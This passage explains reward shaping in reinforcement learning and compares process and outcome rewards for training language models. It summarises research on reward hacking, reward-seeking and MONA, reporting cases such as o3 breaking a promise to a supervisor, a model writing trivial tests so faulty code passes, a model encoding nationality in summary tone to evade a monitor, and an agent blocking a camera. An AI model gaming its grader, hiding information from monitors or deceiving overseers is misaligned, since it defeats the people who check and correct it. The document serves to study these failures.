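The upper level depends on R, so it has little to learn from if the agent never wins. It also can't learn that the wall shots help if the agent never fires them. Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners*, object that the method needs a useful shaping reward to begin with, though the reversed hint shows that even consistently wrong advice can be useful. Their alternative uses a second agent that learns where to add shaping rewards and receives a small penalty each time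 it starts adding them. The rewards have a form similar to potential-based shaping, and Mguni and colleagues prove that they preserve the best policy.

### How the methods compare

The broadest recent comparison favours shaped rewards, at least for robots. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, tested several methods on 29 simulated tasks whose designers had already written detailed shaping rewards. Training on the task reward alone generally did worse than training on the shaping reward alone. Potential-based shaping did no better than the task reward alone. HuRL, which adjusts the weight of the shaping reward on a schedule, beat the task reward alone but not the shaping reward alone.

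Lee and colleagues conclude that the guarantee of policy invariance "rarely holds in practice", but poor training results don't contradict the theorem. They also used the shaping reward as the potential, although its designers had not designed it to estimate each state's value. A potential designed for that might have worked better.

Their own method, HEPO, trains two policies on shared experience. One learns from the shaping reward F alone and serves as a reference. The other learns from (1 + α)R + F, where α rises when this policy does worse on R than the reference and falls when it does better, but never below 0. Across the 29 tasks, HEPO had a 62% chance of beating a policy trained on F alone.

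HEPO's advantage was larger with less polished rewards. Twelve graduate students each wrote a shaping reward for a robot arm that had to open a cabinet. Two got a sign wrong, so their rewards encouraged the arm to move away from the cabinet. In the table, 0 is the performance of a random policy and 1 is the performance with the benchmark's original shaping reward. Each score is an average that leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs.

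| Method | Score | Chance of beating the student's reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| Student's reward alone | 0.44 | – |
| Potential-based shaping | 0.00 | 22% |
| HuRL | 0.00 | 33% |
| HEPO | 0.94 | 73% |

These results cover a single task, and HEPO needs memory for two policies. Automatic methods for finding useful intermediate steps have not replaced such hints. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) reports that leading methods of this kind could not identify necessary steps that earned no reward, and did as poorly as general-purpose algorithms. It also reports that making rewards denser can lower the success rate.

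HEPO is not guaranteed to reach the best policy for R, and it can leave designer bias in place. In the shooting game, a reference policy trained only on the ammunition penalty would never fire, so it would never win. A policy that wins 50% of its games easily beats it, so α falls to 0 and the agent trains on R + F as before, still avoiding the shots at the wall.

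## Rewarding a language model's steps or only its final answer

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, often on maths and programming problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes its solution in steps, and its policy chooses each step based on the problem and the steps so far. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, while a process reward scores each step.

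### One problem, three solutions

To illustrate how people label steps, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, use a short algebra problem. A fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. The numerator is 14. Here are three ways a model might answer:

| Step | Solution A | Solution B | Solution C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call the numerator x | Call the numerator x | Call the numerator x |
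| 2 | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 |
| 3 | 5x = 6x − 14 | 5x = 6x − 7 | 5x = 6x + 14 |
| 4 | x = 14 | x = 7 | x = 14 |
| Outcome reward | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First wrong step | none | 3 | 3 |

Solution C contains two sign errors that cancel out, so it earns the full outcome reward. Solution B earns nothing, although its first two steps are right. If the designer adds a process reward of 0.1 for every step before the first mistake, A earns 1.4 in total, B 0.2 and C 1.2.

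If only the final answer counts, the outcome reward is the final objective R and the process reward is a shaping reward F. The process reward helps with credit assignment because it locates solution B's error at step 3. But if the model is meant to teach algebra, solution C really is worse than solution A, and R should include the reward for correct steps.

A shaping reward of 0.1 per correct step can reward steps that don't help solve the problem. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that step labels usually record whether a step is correct, not whether it makes progress. The line "5 is a prime number" would earn 0.1 even if it were irrelevant. If solution B included 13 such lines before its mistake, it would earn 1.5, more than solution A. The best policy for this reward fills most of the available space with safe, true statements and leaves little room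 for solving the problem.

### Two early comparisons

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of the two approaches in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They trained a model with 70 billion parameters on grade-school word problems. They then measured how often its final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with the right final answer contained at least one wrong step, as in solution C.

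They also trained reward models, which are networks that score solutions. An outcome reward model learns from final answers alone, while a process reward model learns from people's judgements of each step. For each test problem, the language model wrote 96 solutions. The researchers then took a majority vote on the answer or let a reward model's scores decide. These were some of the results:

| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
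|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human-written solutions, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
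| Human-written solutions, then process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

In the last two rows, the researchers used a reward model for reinforcement learning too. With the outcome reward model, they trained the language model on the highest-scoring of 96 complete solutions. With the process reward model, they generated 96 candidates for each step and continued from the best one.

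Feedback on steps made little difference to the number of right answers. It improved the reasoning more, but an outcome reward model provided most of the same benefit. That model's scores for partial solutions agreed better with people's judgements of the steps than with the final results it had learned to predict. Uesato and colleagues warn that this agreement may be specific to their dataset. The reasoning error rates are also rough estimates, based on 200 problems per model. The 3.4% in the table could be anywhere from 0% to 6.8%, depending on whether both human raters must mark an error or only one.

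Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, reached a more favourable conclusion about process feedback. They used harder competition problems and a stronger model (GPT-4 before any reinforcement learning). They also collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions, compared with 9,856 step labels for Uesato and colleagues. They focused on wrong solutions that their current reward model rated highly, since those showed where it was mistaken. The resulting process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems.

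On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, choosing among 100 solutions per question with the process reward model gave the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller experiment in which only the type of feedback differed. Process feedback was still clearly better, whatever the amount of data.

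Unlike Uesato and colleagues, they did not train the language model on these scores. They used the scores only to choose among solutions the model had already written, so it could not learn what the reward model overrates. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on process reward models can exploit systematic errors in the scores without reasoning any better.

The way a program combines the step scores also affects whether it favors short or long solutions. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the estimated probabilities that each step was correct. Under this rule, padding can never raise the score, but long solutions are at a disadvantage. If every step has a 98% chance of being correct, a solution with five steps scores 0.90 and one with twenty scores 0.67. Adding the step scores instead favors long solutions and rewards padding.

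### Training on answers alone

The best-known success of outcome rewards came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1. To make an experimental version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek took a pretrained model and trained it with two rewards calculated by fixed rules, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required markers. During training, the share of problems it solved on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It also learned to write longer solutions and recheck its own work, although nobody had told it how to reason.

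DeepSeek's researchers had also tried process reward models, and gave three reasons for setting them aside:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to say what counts as one step.
- It is hard to judge whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and people can't label enough steps by hand.
- A learned judge of steps leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra resources and complicates the whole process.

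They still considered such models useful for choosing among finished solutions, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used theirs. They called their own attempt a failure but did not claim that the approach could never work.

R1-Zero could do without step rewards partly because it already solved 15.6% of hard problems when training began. It therefore got frequent rewards from the start and didn't face the exploration problem of the lock with twenty choices.

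In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) studied learning from final answers in a setting where they could inspect every step. They first trained a small model to apply simple rules for rewriting strings of symbols, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model learned to solve problems that were not in its training data. Because the researchers knew exactly what the earlier training contained, they could study whether the model was learning new procedures or just using old ones more often. That is hard to establish for a model like R1-Zero, whose earlier training data included much of the internet.

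### Rewarding progress

A process reward can avoid rewarding true but useless statements by measuring how much each step changes a helper model's chance of success, as Setlur and colleagues recommend in *Rewarding Progress*.

Suppose a helper solves the fraction problem 60% of the time from the beginning. Its chance rises to 90% once the correct equation is on the page, and falls to 5% after a mistake in step 3. The progress rewards might then be:

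| Step | Solution A | Solution B | Solution C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| 4 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| Total | 0.40 | −0.60 | 0.40 |

A true but useless line would earn about 0, because it leaves the chance of success unchanged.

These rewards are very close to potential-based shaping. Let V(s) be the helper's chance of success from the partial solution s. Adding a step to a text always leads to the same longer text s′, so the progress reward, with a weight α, is

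F = α[V(s′) − V(s)]

With γ = 1, this has the potential-based form, with αV as the potential. The one difference is at the end. Potential-based shaping requires the final potential to be 0, but the chance of success for a finished solution is 1 or 0, depending on whether the answer is right. It therefore equals R. The terms in between cancel, and the total reward is

R + α[R − V(s₀)] = (1 + α)R − αV(s₀)

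where s₀ is the problem before the model has written anything. The model can't affect V(s₀), so the progress rewards amount to multiplying R by 1 + α and subtracting a constant. This leaves the best policies unchanged, even if the helper is poor.

It also means solutions A and C earn the same total. The first mistake in C loses 0.85, but the second earns it back. A designer who wants correct reasoning for its own sake therefore can't rely on progress rewards and has to include the quality of the steps in R.

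The argument assumes that the learning algorithm counts the rewards of all later steps. If it scores each step only by that step's own progress, the terms no longer cancel, and the model learns to write what would help the helper. Suppose the helper is good at algebra, but the model does better by trying numbers. Writing an equation then earns a reward even though it doesn't improve the model's own chance of success. This may partly explain why the small language model that Prakash and Buvanesh trained on path-tracing failed even with strong helpers.

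Designers also have to estimate the chance of success. A common method, included in the experiments in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025), samples eight continuations from each step and counts how many end in the right answer. If the true chance is 50%, an estimate from eight attempts has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. These errors cancel over a whole solution if the program uses the same estimate when the model arrives at a step and when it leaves, but they still add noise to the individual rewards. A solution with twenty steps also needs 160 continuations.

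Many reward models, including the outcome reward model that Uesato and colleagues trained, learn to predict this chance of success. A designer who rewards each step with the prediction itself, instead of the change in it, confuses reward with value. After the language model writes the correct equation, every harmless extra line would earn it another 0.9.

In reinforcement learning experiments on maths problems, Setlur and colleagues report that training with progress rewards was five to six times as efficient as training with an outcome reward model, and that final accuracy was more than 6% higher. If the progress rewards left the best policy unchanged, accuracy was higher because training came closer to that policy.

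### Rewards for an agent's turns

Language models increasingly work as agents that search the web, run programs and edit files over many turns, each consisting of an action and the response to it. A task may take dozens of turns and end in a single success or failure, so credit assignment is harder than in a short maths solution.

Judging an agent's individual turns is also harder than judging steps in maths, where a step either follows from the previous ones or doesn't. As *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains, an agent's action is rarely right or wrong in itself, and its worth has to be estimated from what eventually happens. For example, opening the wrong file may waste a turn or reveal the cause of a bug.

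Some parts of a turn are easy to check, such as whether a search ran without an error. Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2025) used turn-level credit to train agents to search for information and then answer a question (*Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment*). Their agent used the search tool successfully every time and gave exactly the right answer to 50% of the questions. Agents trained with credit only for the whole attempt failed to use the tool and got 20% to 30% right. The turn-level credit seems to have helped mainly by teaching the agent to search at all, since otherwise it could only answer from memory.

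That task needed few turns. In a longer one, rewarding each successful search could teach the model to search when it doesn't need to. If a search earns 0.2 and the right answer earns 1, five needless searches earn as much as the answer. The designer can cap the reward, as Andre and Teller did for kicks of the ball, or give it only for the first search.

A training method can give single turns their own credit without rewarding each one separately. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) have an agent attempt the same task many times and compare what it did in situations that occur in several attempts. If the agent opened the fridge in some attempts and the cupboard in others, and the attempts where it opened the fridge went better, opening the fridge gets more credit. Compared with a standard method that gives every turn in an attempt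 the same credit, this raised success by more than 12 percentage points on simulated household tasks and more than 9 on an online shopping task. The method depends on situations recurring, which is common in a simulated kitchen but much rarer when an agent writes long texts.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* replaces the learned judge with a program that checks whether each operation's input and output are of the declared type, for example whether a step that should return a date did return one. Persuasive text might lead a learned judge to accept a wrong type, but it has no effect on a type check. A pointless step can still pass, so rewarding every passed check would again favour padding.

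### Length, format and the tastes of reward models

Developers who train mainly on outcomes often add small rewards for the length or format of a response. A penalty on length works much like the fine for missed shots. Suppose a model solves 70% of its problems, and checking its work would raise this to 80% but add 2,000 tokens (the pieces of words a language model writes). If a correct answer earns 1 point and each token loses 0.0001, checking adds an average of 0.10 for correctness but subtracts 0.20 for length, so the model learns not to check. Checking would raise the total reward only if the penalty were below 0.00005 per token.

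The penalty belongs in R if the developer is willing to give up some accuracy to save money and waiting time. If the developer just believes that good reasoning is concise, the penalty is a hint, and it causes the model to give ten fewer correct answers in every hundred.

R1-Zero's format reward had less influence on how the model solved problems, since the model can put any solution between two markers. The format also made it easy for a program to separate the answer from the reasoning. R1-Zero often mixed languages in its reasoning, so when DeepSeek's researchers trained R1, they added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This slightly lowered the model's performance, but they kept it because people found the reasoning easier to read, which was part of what they wanted.

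For open-ended requests, such as advice or an essay, no program can check the answer, so developers usually train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses and use its score in place of R. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five high-quality reward models and found biases related to length, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and overconfidence, despite earlier work on these problems. They also found two new problems. The scores depended on whether a response was in the style of a particular language model, and on the order of the answers.

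These biases can have the same effect as a badly chosen shaping reward. If a reward model gives higher scores to longer responses, a language model trained on it learns to write longer responses, as if the designer had added a bonus per word. The designer didn't choose this bias, which may have come from people's choices between responses, if the more helpful responses in the data also tended to be longer. Removing F would not remove the bias, because the reward model's score takes the place of R.

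Fein and colleagues correct the simpler biases, which come from such accidental correlations, by changing the reward model's internal workings after training. They call this mechanistic reward shaping, although it removes something from the reward, while ordinary shaping adds to it. The method reduced the biases they targeted without making the scores worse in other respects, and it needed few labelled examples. More complex biases are harder to correct this way.

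### Learning what the grader rewards

Checking only the result keeps the designer's beliefs about good reasoning out of the reward, but the check may have gaps. For example, a program may pass its tests and still be wrong. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four small environments with deliberate loopholes, including one that let the model tamper with its reward and one that let it evaluate its own work. Models trained in these environments often learned to use the loopholes without being told to.

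Outcome training may also teach a more general habit. A model can earn a high reward from the grader, the program that scores its work, by trying to do what the user asks or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, both habits lead to the same behaviour and the same return.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the second habit reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking because a model may hack its reward by skipping difficult tests out of habit, without considering the grader, and a reward-seeking model may behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

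To tell the two habits apart, the researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what a model believed about its grader:

1. They wrote thousands of documents, such as invented news articles and memos, according to which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. For example, the grader might favour double quotation marks and users single ones.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped.
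3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used double quotation marks.

A model that ignores both parties would write the same way in both cases. The more often the copies follow the grader, the larger the gap between them. The researchers gave the two parties opposing preferences because an earlier version of the test described only one party's preference, and models sometimes concluded that everyone else probably shared it.

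They first tried the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. It identified the right party in most cases. The exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attributed this to weak training of that model.

They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more with the grader. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership. The trend was clear on short programming problems but mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks. The researchers considered other explanations, such as later versions absorbing the documents better,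 and found none accounted for the results.

In another test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then could finish its task only by using it. This time the documents concerned honesty. Some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others learned the reverse. The table shows how often they broke the promise:

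| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was therefore more honest than the other when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and far less honest when it believed the opposite. A developer who tested it only under a grader that rewards honesty would have overestimated its honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

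The method also gave plausible results for models trained to cheat. Redwood Research, a safety research group, had taught two open models to exploit weaknesses in their tests. This training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, this difference fits Redwood's view that Kimi had learned to cheat to a lesser degree.

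Højmark and colleagues suspect that outcome-based training is the main cause of reward-seeking, but they had no version of o3 trained on process rewards for comparison. Process rewards might also encourage reward-seeking, because a grader still judges the model and does so more often.

The result may not hold for all models. The blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after its training on checkable answers, and found no increase in siding with the grader. One course project is not enough to tell whether the difference comes from the model, its training or the details of the test.

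Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. One such pressure may be greater variety in training, which *Physics of RL* hypothesizes makes reward-seeking more likely. The hypothesis relies on a simple mathematical model in which enough variety can make reasoning about reward dominant even if it is very unlikely at first.

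Suppose a model trains for 100,000 episodes, divided evenly among the kinds of task. It gets 10,000 episodes to learn the habits that suit each kind if there are ten kinds, but only 100 if there are a thousand. In both cases, it can practise working out what the grader rewards in all 100,000 episodes.

But trying to do what the user asks also works everywhere, so variety alone doesn't determine whether a model learns to do that or to seek reward. The two strategies earn different rewards only where the grader is wrong. If a grader accepts a program that passes the tests by cheating, a model that looks for what the grader rewards will score higher than one that tries to write a correct program. Each such error gives reward-seeking an advantage, whether the grader checks the final answer or the steps.

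## When the designer's judgement guards against a flawed objective

The argument for training on the final objective alone has three premises:

1. The objective is right, so a policy with a higher return on R is always a better policy.
2. Designers often misjudge the means, so a shaping reward is likely to contain mistakes.
3. The learner is strong enough to find good means by itself in the training available.

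If all three premises hold, a shaping reward is of little use and may do harm. The rewards from the driving papers and the food-and-water grid support the second premise. The third held for the strongest Generals.io agent but fails for an agent that must open the lock with twenty choices by chance. Designer bias and the learning shortfall are both measured by success under R, so they are a poor guide if the first premise is false.

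Suppose the 20 shots at the wall still raise the agent's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, but only because a bug freezes the opponent's program when enough bullets hit a nearby wall. The designer wants an agent that plays well and would not count these wins. As before, the penalty for missed shots stops the agent from firing at the wall. The loss equation still gives a designer bias of 10 percentage points, even though the designer is glad to lose those wins.

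### Outcomes that stand in for what people want

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, point out that winning is clearly defined in chess and fairly well defined in the strategy game StarCraft, though StarCraft players may assume unstated rules, such as a limit on a player's actions per minute. For an agent that holds conversations or operates a computer, it is hard to write down any reward that matches what people want.

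In such cases the designer usually rewards something measurable instead. A developer who wants good software rewards programs that pass tests. One who wants helpful answers rewards high ratings, which a model can also earn by telling users what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that is trained to make a profit using a computer and discovers it can do so by emailing people ransomware, which locks their files until they pay.

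If R is only a stand-in for what the designer wants, a stronger learner can make the result worse. A weak agent may never find the bug in the opponent's program, while a strong one will exploit it in every game. The third premise then becomes an argument against training on R alone. Training on outcomes may also teach a language model to work out what its grader rewards, as the experiments on o3 suggested.

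People can't always tell a discovery from an exploit. In a 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues argue that the move was good because the reward in Go is exactly right. When the reward may be wrong, a strange strategy with a high score could be either something nobody had thought of or a case that the reward handles badly.

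### When style is part of the goal

In a milder case, the designer can see what the objective leaves out. Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning* describes an agent that had to get past two walls and reach a goal as quickly as possible. It learned the shortest path, which ran right along the walls. In a video game this looks wrong, because a human player would keep nearer the middle.

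The designer cares how the movement looks, so a penalty for being close to a wall is part of the objective here rather than a hint, and it belongs in the reward function R. Its size is hard to choose. With too much weight on style, the agent kept too far from the walls, or went to the point farthest from them and ignored the goal.

The researchers found it easier to recognise the style than to write a formula for it. Acting as the designers, they made about 50 choices between pairs of short clips and trained a network to infer a style reward from those choices.

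They then added this reward in a potential-based form and report that the agent kept both its speed and its style. That form is an odd choice for a style the designer wants to keep, because if the shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, the path along the walls is still the best, and the agent should return to it with enough training.

Their other method fits the purpose better. The designer sets a minimum for the task reward, and the program gives style as much weight as it can without going below that minimum. The agent started with a task reward of 150, so with a minimum of 150 it had no performance to give up and stayed close to the walls. As the researchers lowered the minimum to 110, it moved further from them. If the agent loses one point per second, the designer can set the minimum as a time limit, such as 15 seconds, which is more meaningful than a ratio of two rewards.

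### Approval in place of later rewards

Anyone watching can see an agent scrape along a wall. Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, wanted a method that works even when nobody notices what the agent is doing wrong. They call it Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. In ordinary training, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it. Under MONA, the agent learns to choose the action with the highest

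r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward and A is the approval of an overseer, who estimates how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer can be a person, a group or a program. Later rewards never count towards earlier actions, so the agent's incentive to plan ahead has to come from the overseer.

Approval is a kind of shaping reward, and it rewards the value of a position directly. In ordinary training, rewarding positions this way made the agent in the shooting game aim forever without firing. MONA avoids this problem because the agent doesn't add up approvals over time and only compares the actions it could take at one moment.

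Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the expected V* of the next state, MONA finds the best policy for R. If approval instead reflects how well an expert would do from the next state, the agent does at least as well as the expert and possibly better, so MONA can improve on imitation.

The method targets reward hacks that need at least two steps, such as disabling a sensor and then exploiting its absence. It does not stop an agent from misleading the overseer with a single action. It also removes only the incentive for multi-step hacks, so a model might still attempt one because of habits it learned elsewhere.

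### Writing easy tests

In the first of three experiments, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, and another model rated whether they were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Then it wrote a program and was rewarded for the share of its own tests that the program passed. The rating of the tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for the program.

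The following numbers are invented, but they show the incentive. Suppose the rater slightly prefers thorough tests, and the model's programs pass 60% of thorough tests and all of the easy ones:

| | Thorough tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Reward for the program | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Total | 0.70 | 1.08 |

Ordinary training rewards the model's choice of tests according to the total, so the model learns to write easy tests. It learns to write thorough tests under MONA because only the first row counts towards the reward for that choice.

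The real experiment had the same result. When asked to remove consecutive duplicates from a list, the model that had ordinary training wrote tests that checked only whether an empty list gives an empty list, then wrote a program that always returned an empty list. Over ten runs with each method, ordinary training led to higher scores on the model's own tests, while MONA led to programs that did better on separate tests the model had not written. The paper plots these scores without stating the final values.

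Both methods used the same rewards, including the reward for the first step. Rewarding a step therefore isn't enough to prevent this kind of hacking if training also passes the final reward back to that step.

In the 2025 podcast interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan asked Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, why MONA did not also learn to write easy tests, since an easy test can be perfectly correct. Lindner replied that the rater probably favoured more thorough tests somewhat, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. Without that preference, he would expect training to push the model neither way, so the result would depend on which tests it tended to write at the start. The researchers did not test this, but MONA's success here probably relied on the rater's slight preference for the right behaviour.

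The model also sometimes cheated within the second step, by writing a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. A penalty for long programs discouraged this. The setup was also artificial in that the researchers told Gemini to act as a bad programmer, because it was already good at such problems and they wanted to leave room for improvement.

### Hidden nationality and a blocked camera

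In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers had built the data so that the rewarded decision matched the applicant's finances in 70% of cases and the applicant's nationality in all of them. A matching decision earned 1 and any other decision −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most

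0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4

In five runs with each method, ordinary training exceeded this limit, while MONA roughly reached it. The monitor found almost nothing with either method, with average penalties below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the model with ordinary training did much worse, so it must have been using that information. It seems to have encoded the nationality in the tone of the summary. For the same income and expenses, one summary described a Welsh applicant as having a very low debt-to-income ratio, and another described an English applicant as having very little disposable income.

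The researchers later discovered that in one run they had accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the results were almost the same. The monitor therefore may not have taught the model to hide nationality. They suspect that the model's earlier safety training had already made it reluctant to mention nationality. The final reward then taught it to pass on the information in another way.

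The third experiment used a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The designer wants the agent to push one box into the hole. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block its view with one box, push in the other, and then push in the first. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the extra steps reduce the reward by at most 0.50, and pushing in the second box always increases the total.

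The overseer's approval was based on the values of a policy that pushes in only one box. Under MONA, which trained the agent with this approval and ignored later rewards, the agent did what the designer wanted. When the researchers counted rewards over more steps, it began to block the camera. In a version with neural networks, the agent learned to cheat in two of three ordinary training runs. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used the released data to calculate final rates of 91.5% for cheating and 7.7% for doing the intended task under ordinary training. With MONA, the rates were 0% and 99.9%.

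The approval didn't have to be perfect. When the researchers added random errors to it, the agent had to look more steps ahead to do the task well. Lindner said it could still do so without cheating when it looked roughly 5 to 15 steps ahead. He acknowledged that random errors are fairly harmless, and that an overseer who consistently makes the same mistake could cause more trouble.

### What the overseer may look at

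The overseer has to judge an action without seeing its results. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's opinion with a test. A fixed copy of the model made the loan decision from each summary, and the reward for that decision served as approval. The model again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, because this improved the copy's decisions.

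Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of possible overseers. The safest one approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally, which rules out every plan the overseer could not carry out. An overseer who predicts how useful an action will be can approve more plans, since it is easier to judge a plan than to invent one. A prediction market allows still more, but its traders might foresee a high reward and bet on it without caring how the agent gets it. If the overseer waits to see the outcome and bases approval on it, MONA becomes ordinary training.

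### The price of being understood

MONA stops the agent from learning to fire at the wall, even if the shots would help it win later. At each step, the overseer compares firing at the wall with an alternative such as taking cover, and prefers taking cover. The agent may win more often after firing at the wall, but those later wins don't add to the reward for the shots. A later advantage affects that reward only if the overseer foresees it. With the ammunition penalty, by contrast, a large enough advantage would have outweighed the penalty.

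If the shots scare the opponent off, this costs the agent a good tactic. If they trigger the bug, it prevents an exploit that the designer may not know about. Farquhar and colleagues say that the choice depends on how much good or harm unfamiliar strategies could do and how likely the agent is to learn each kind. Suppose a strange tactic is a genuine improvement with probability q, in which case it gains g, and otherwise does harm h. Allowing it is worthwhile on average only if

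q · g > (1 − q) · h

If the harm would be ten times the gain, q has to be above 10/11, or about 91%. In a video game the harm is usually small, so it makes sense to let the agent experiment. An agent with access to other people's money could do far more damage.

A compromise is to count rewards for a fixed number of steps and then add the overseer's approval of the position the agent has reached. If this period covers all 20 shots, the overseer can see that the opponent has left its good position, and approves. But any hack that fits within the period also becomes possible. Looking further ahead usually makes an agent more capable, but not always. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. Lindner advises choosing the longest period in which the agent could not do catastrophic harm or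 set up a plan that people couldn't recover from.

It is unclear how much ability an agent loses when it is trained with MONA. Farquhar and colleagues think it would have been difficult, if not impossible, for AlphaGo to learn Move 37 this way. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure. Lee Sedol and the commentators took the move seriously once it was played, so a panel of experts might have approved of it. Filan suggested measuring the loss directly by training a Go program with approval from a program that plays like a strong amateur, then seeing how far the student surpasses its overseer. Lindner liked the idea and expected that such a program could become significantly superhuman, while missing some exceptional moves.

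### Ngo and Shah on approval and reward

Two AI safety researchers, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah (later the senior author of *MONA*), argued about this kind of training in 2020. Ngo thought that it gave up a lot for no clear gain in safety. In ordinary training, the designer only has to recognise a good result and the agent works out which actions led to it, whereas here an overseer has to judge every action in advance. Ngo argued that AlphaGo's developers would have needed years or decades longer if they had needed to understand the advantages of each move before training the program to make it.

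Ngo also showed that every approval signal has an equivalent reward. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in state s. An agent with ordinary training learns the same preferences from the reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. Suppose γ = 1 and the overseer gives 0.35 to moving behind a doorway and 0.30 to staying in the open, and the best action at the next step gets 0.35 in either case. The equivalent rewards are 0 for moving to the doorway and −0.05 for staying. If approval leads to good behaviour, so does this reward, and if the reward encourages dangerous long-term plans, so does the approval.

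Shah accepted the equivalence and agreed that approval is a handicap when people can specify the reward correctly. But he thought a small error in a reward can make a disastrous policy the best one, while a small error in approval is unlikely to. His example was the boat that circled the lagoon to collect points. A person judging each action would not have approved of turning in circles.

The formula helps explain how both could be right. If the overseer rates the best action in some state 0.05 too high, the equivalent reward is 0.05 too high for taking that action, but also 0.05 too low for arriving in that state. The two errors cancel, so the agent gains nothing by returning repeatedly. But if a designer writes a reward by hand that overvalues a repeatable step by 0.05, nothing cancels the error, and a hundred repetitions earn an extra 5.

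But an overseer's errors may not be small or isolated. Ngo gave the example of an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine how the book will continue. If the imagined propaganda is persuasive, the overseer approves of the first paragraph and every later step. An overseer who can't predict the book in that much detail is safe from the propaganda, but probably also can't judge the early steps of a complicated project, such as making the right bolts for a rocket months before anyone needs them.

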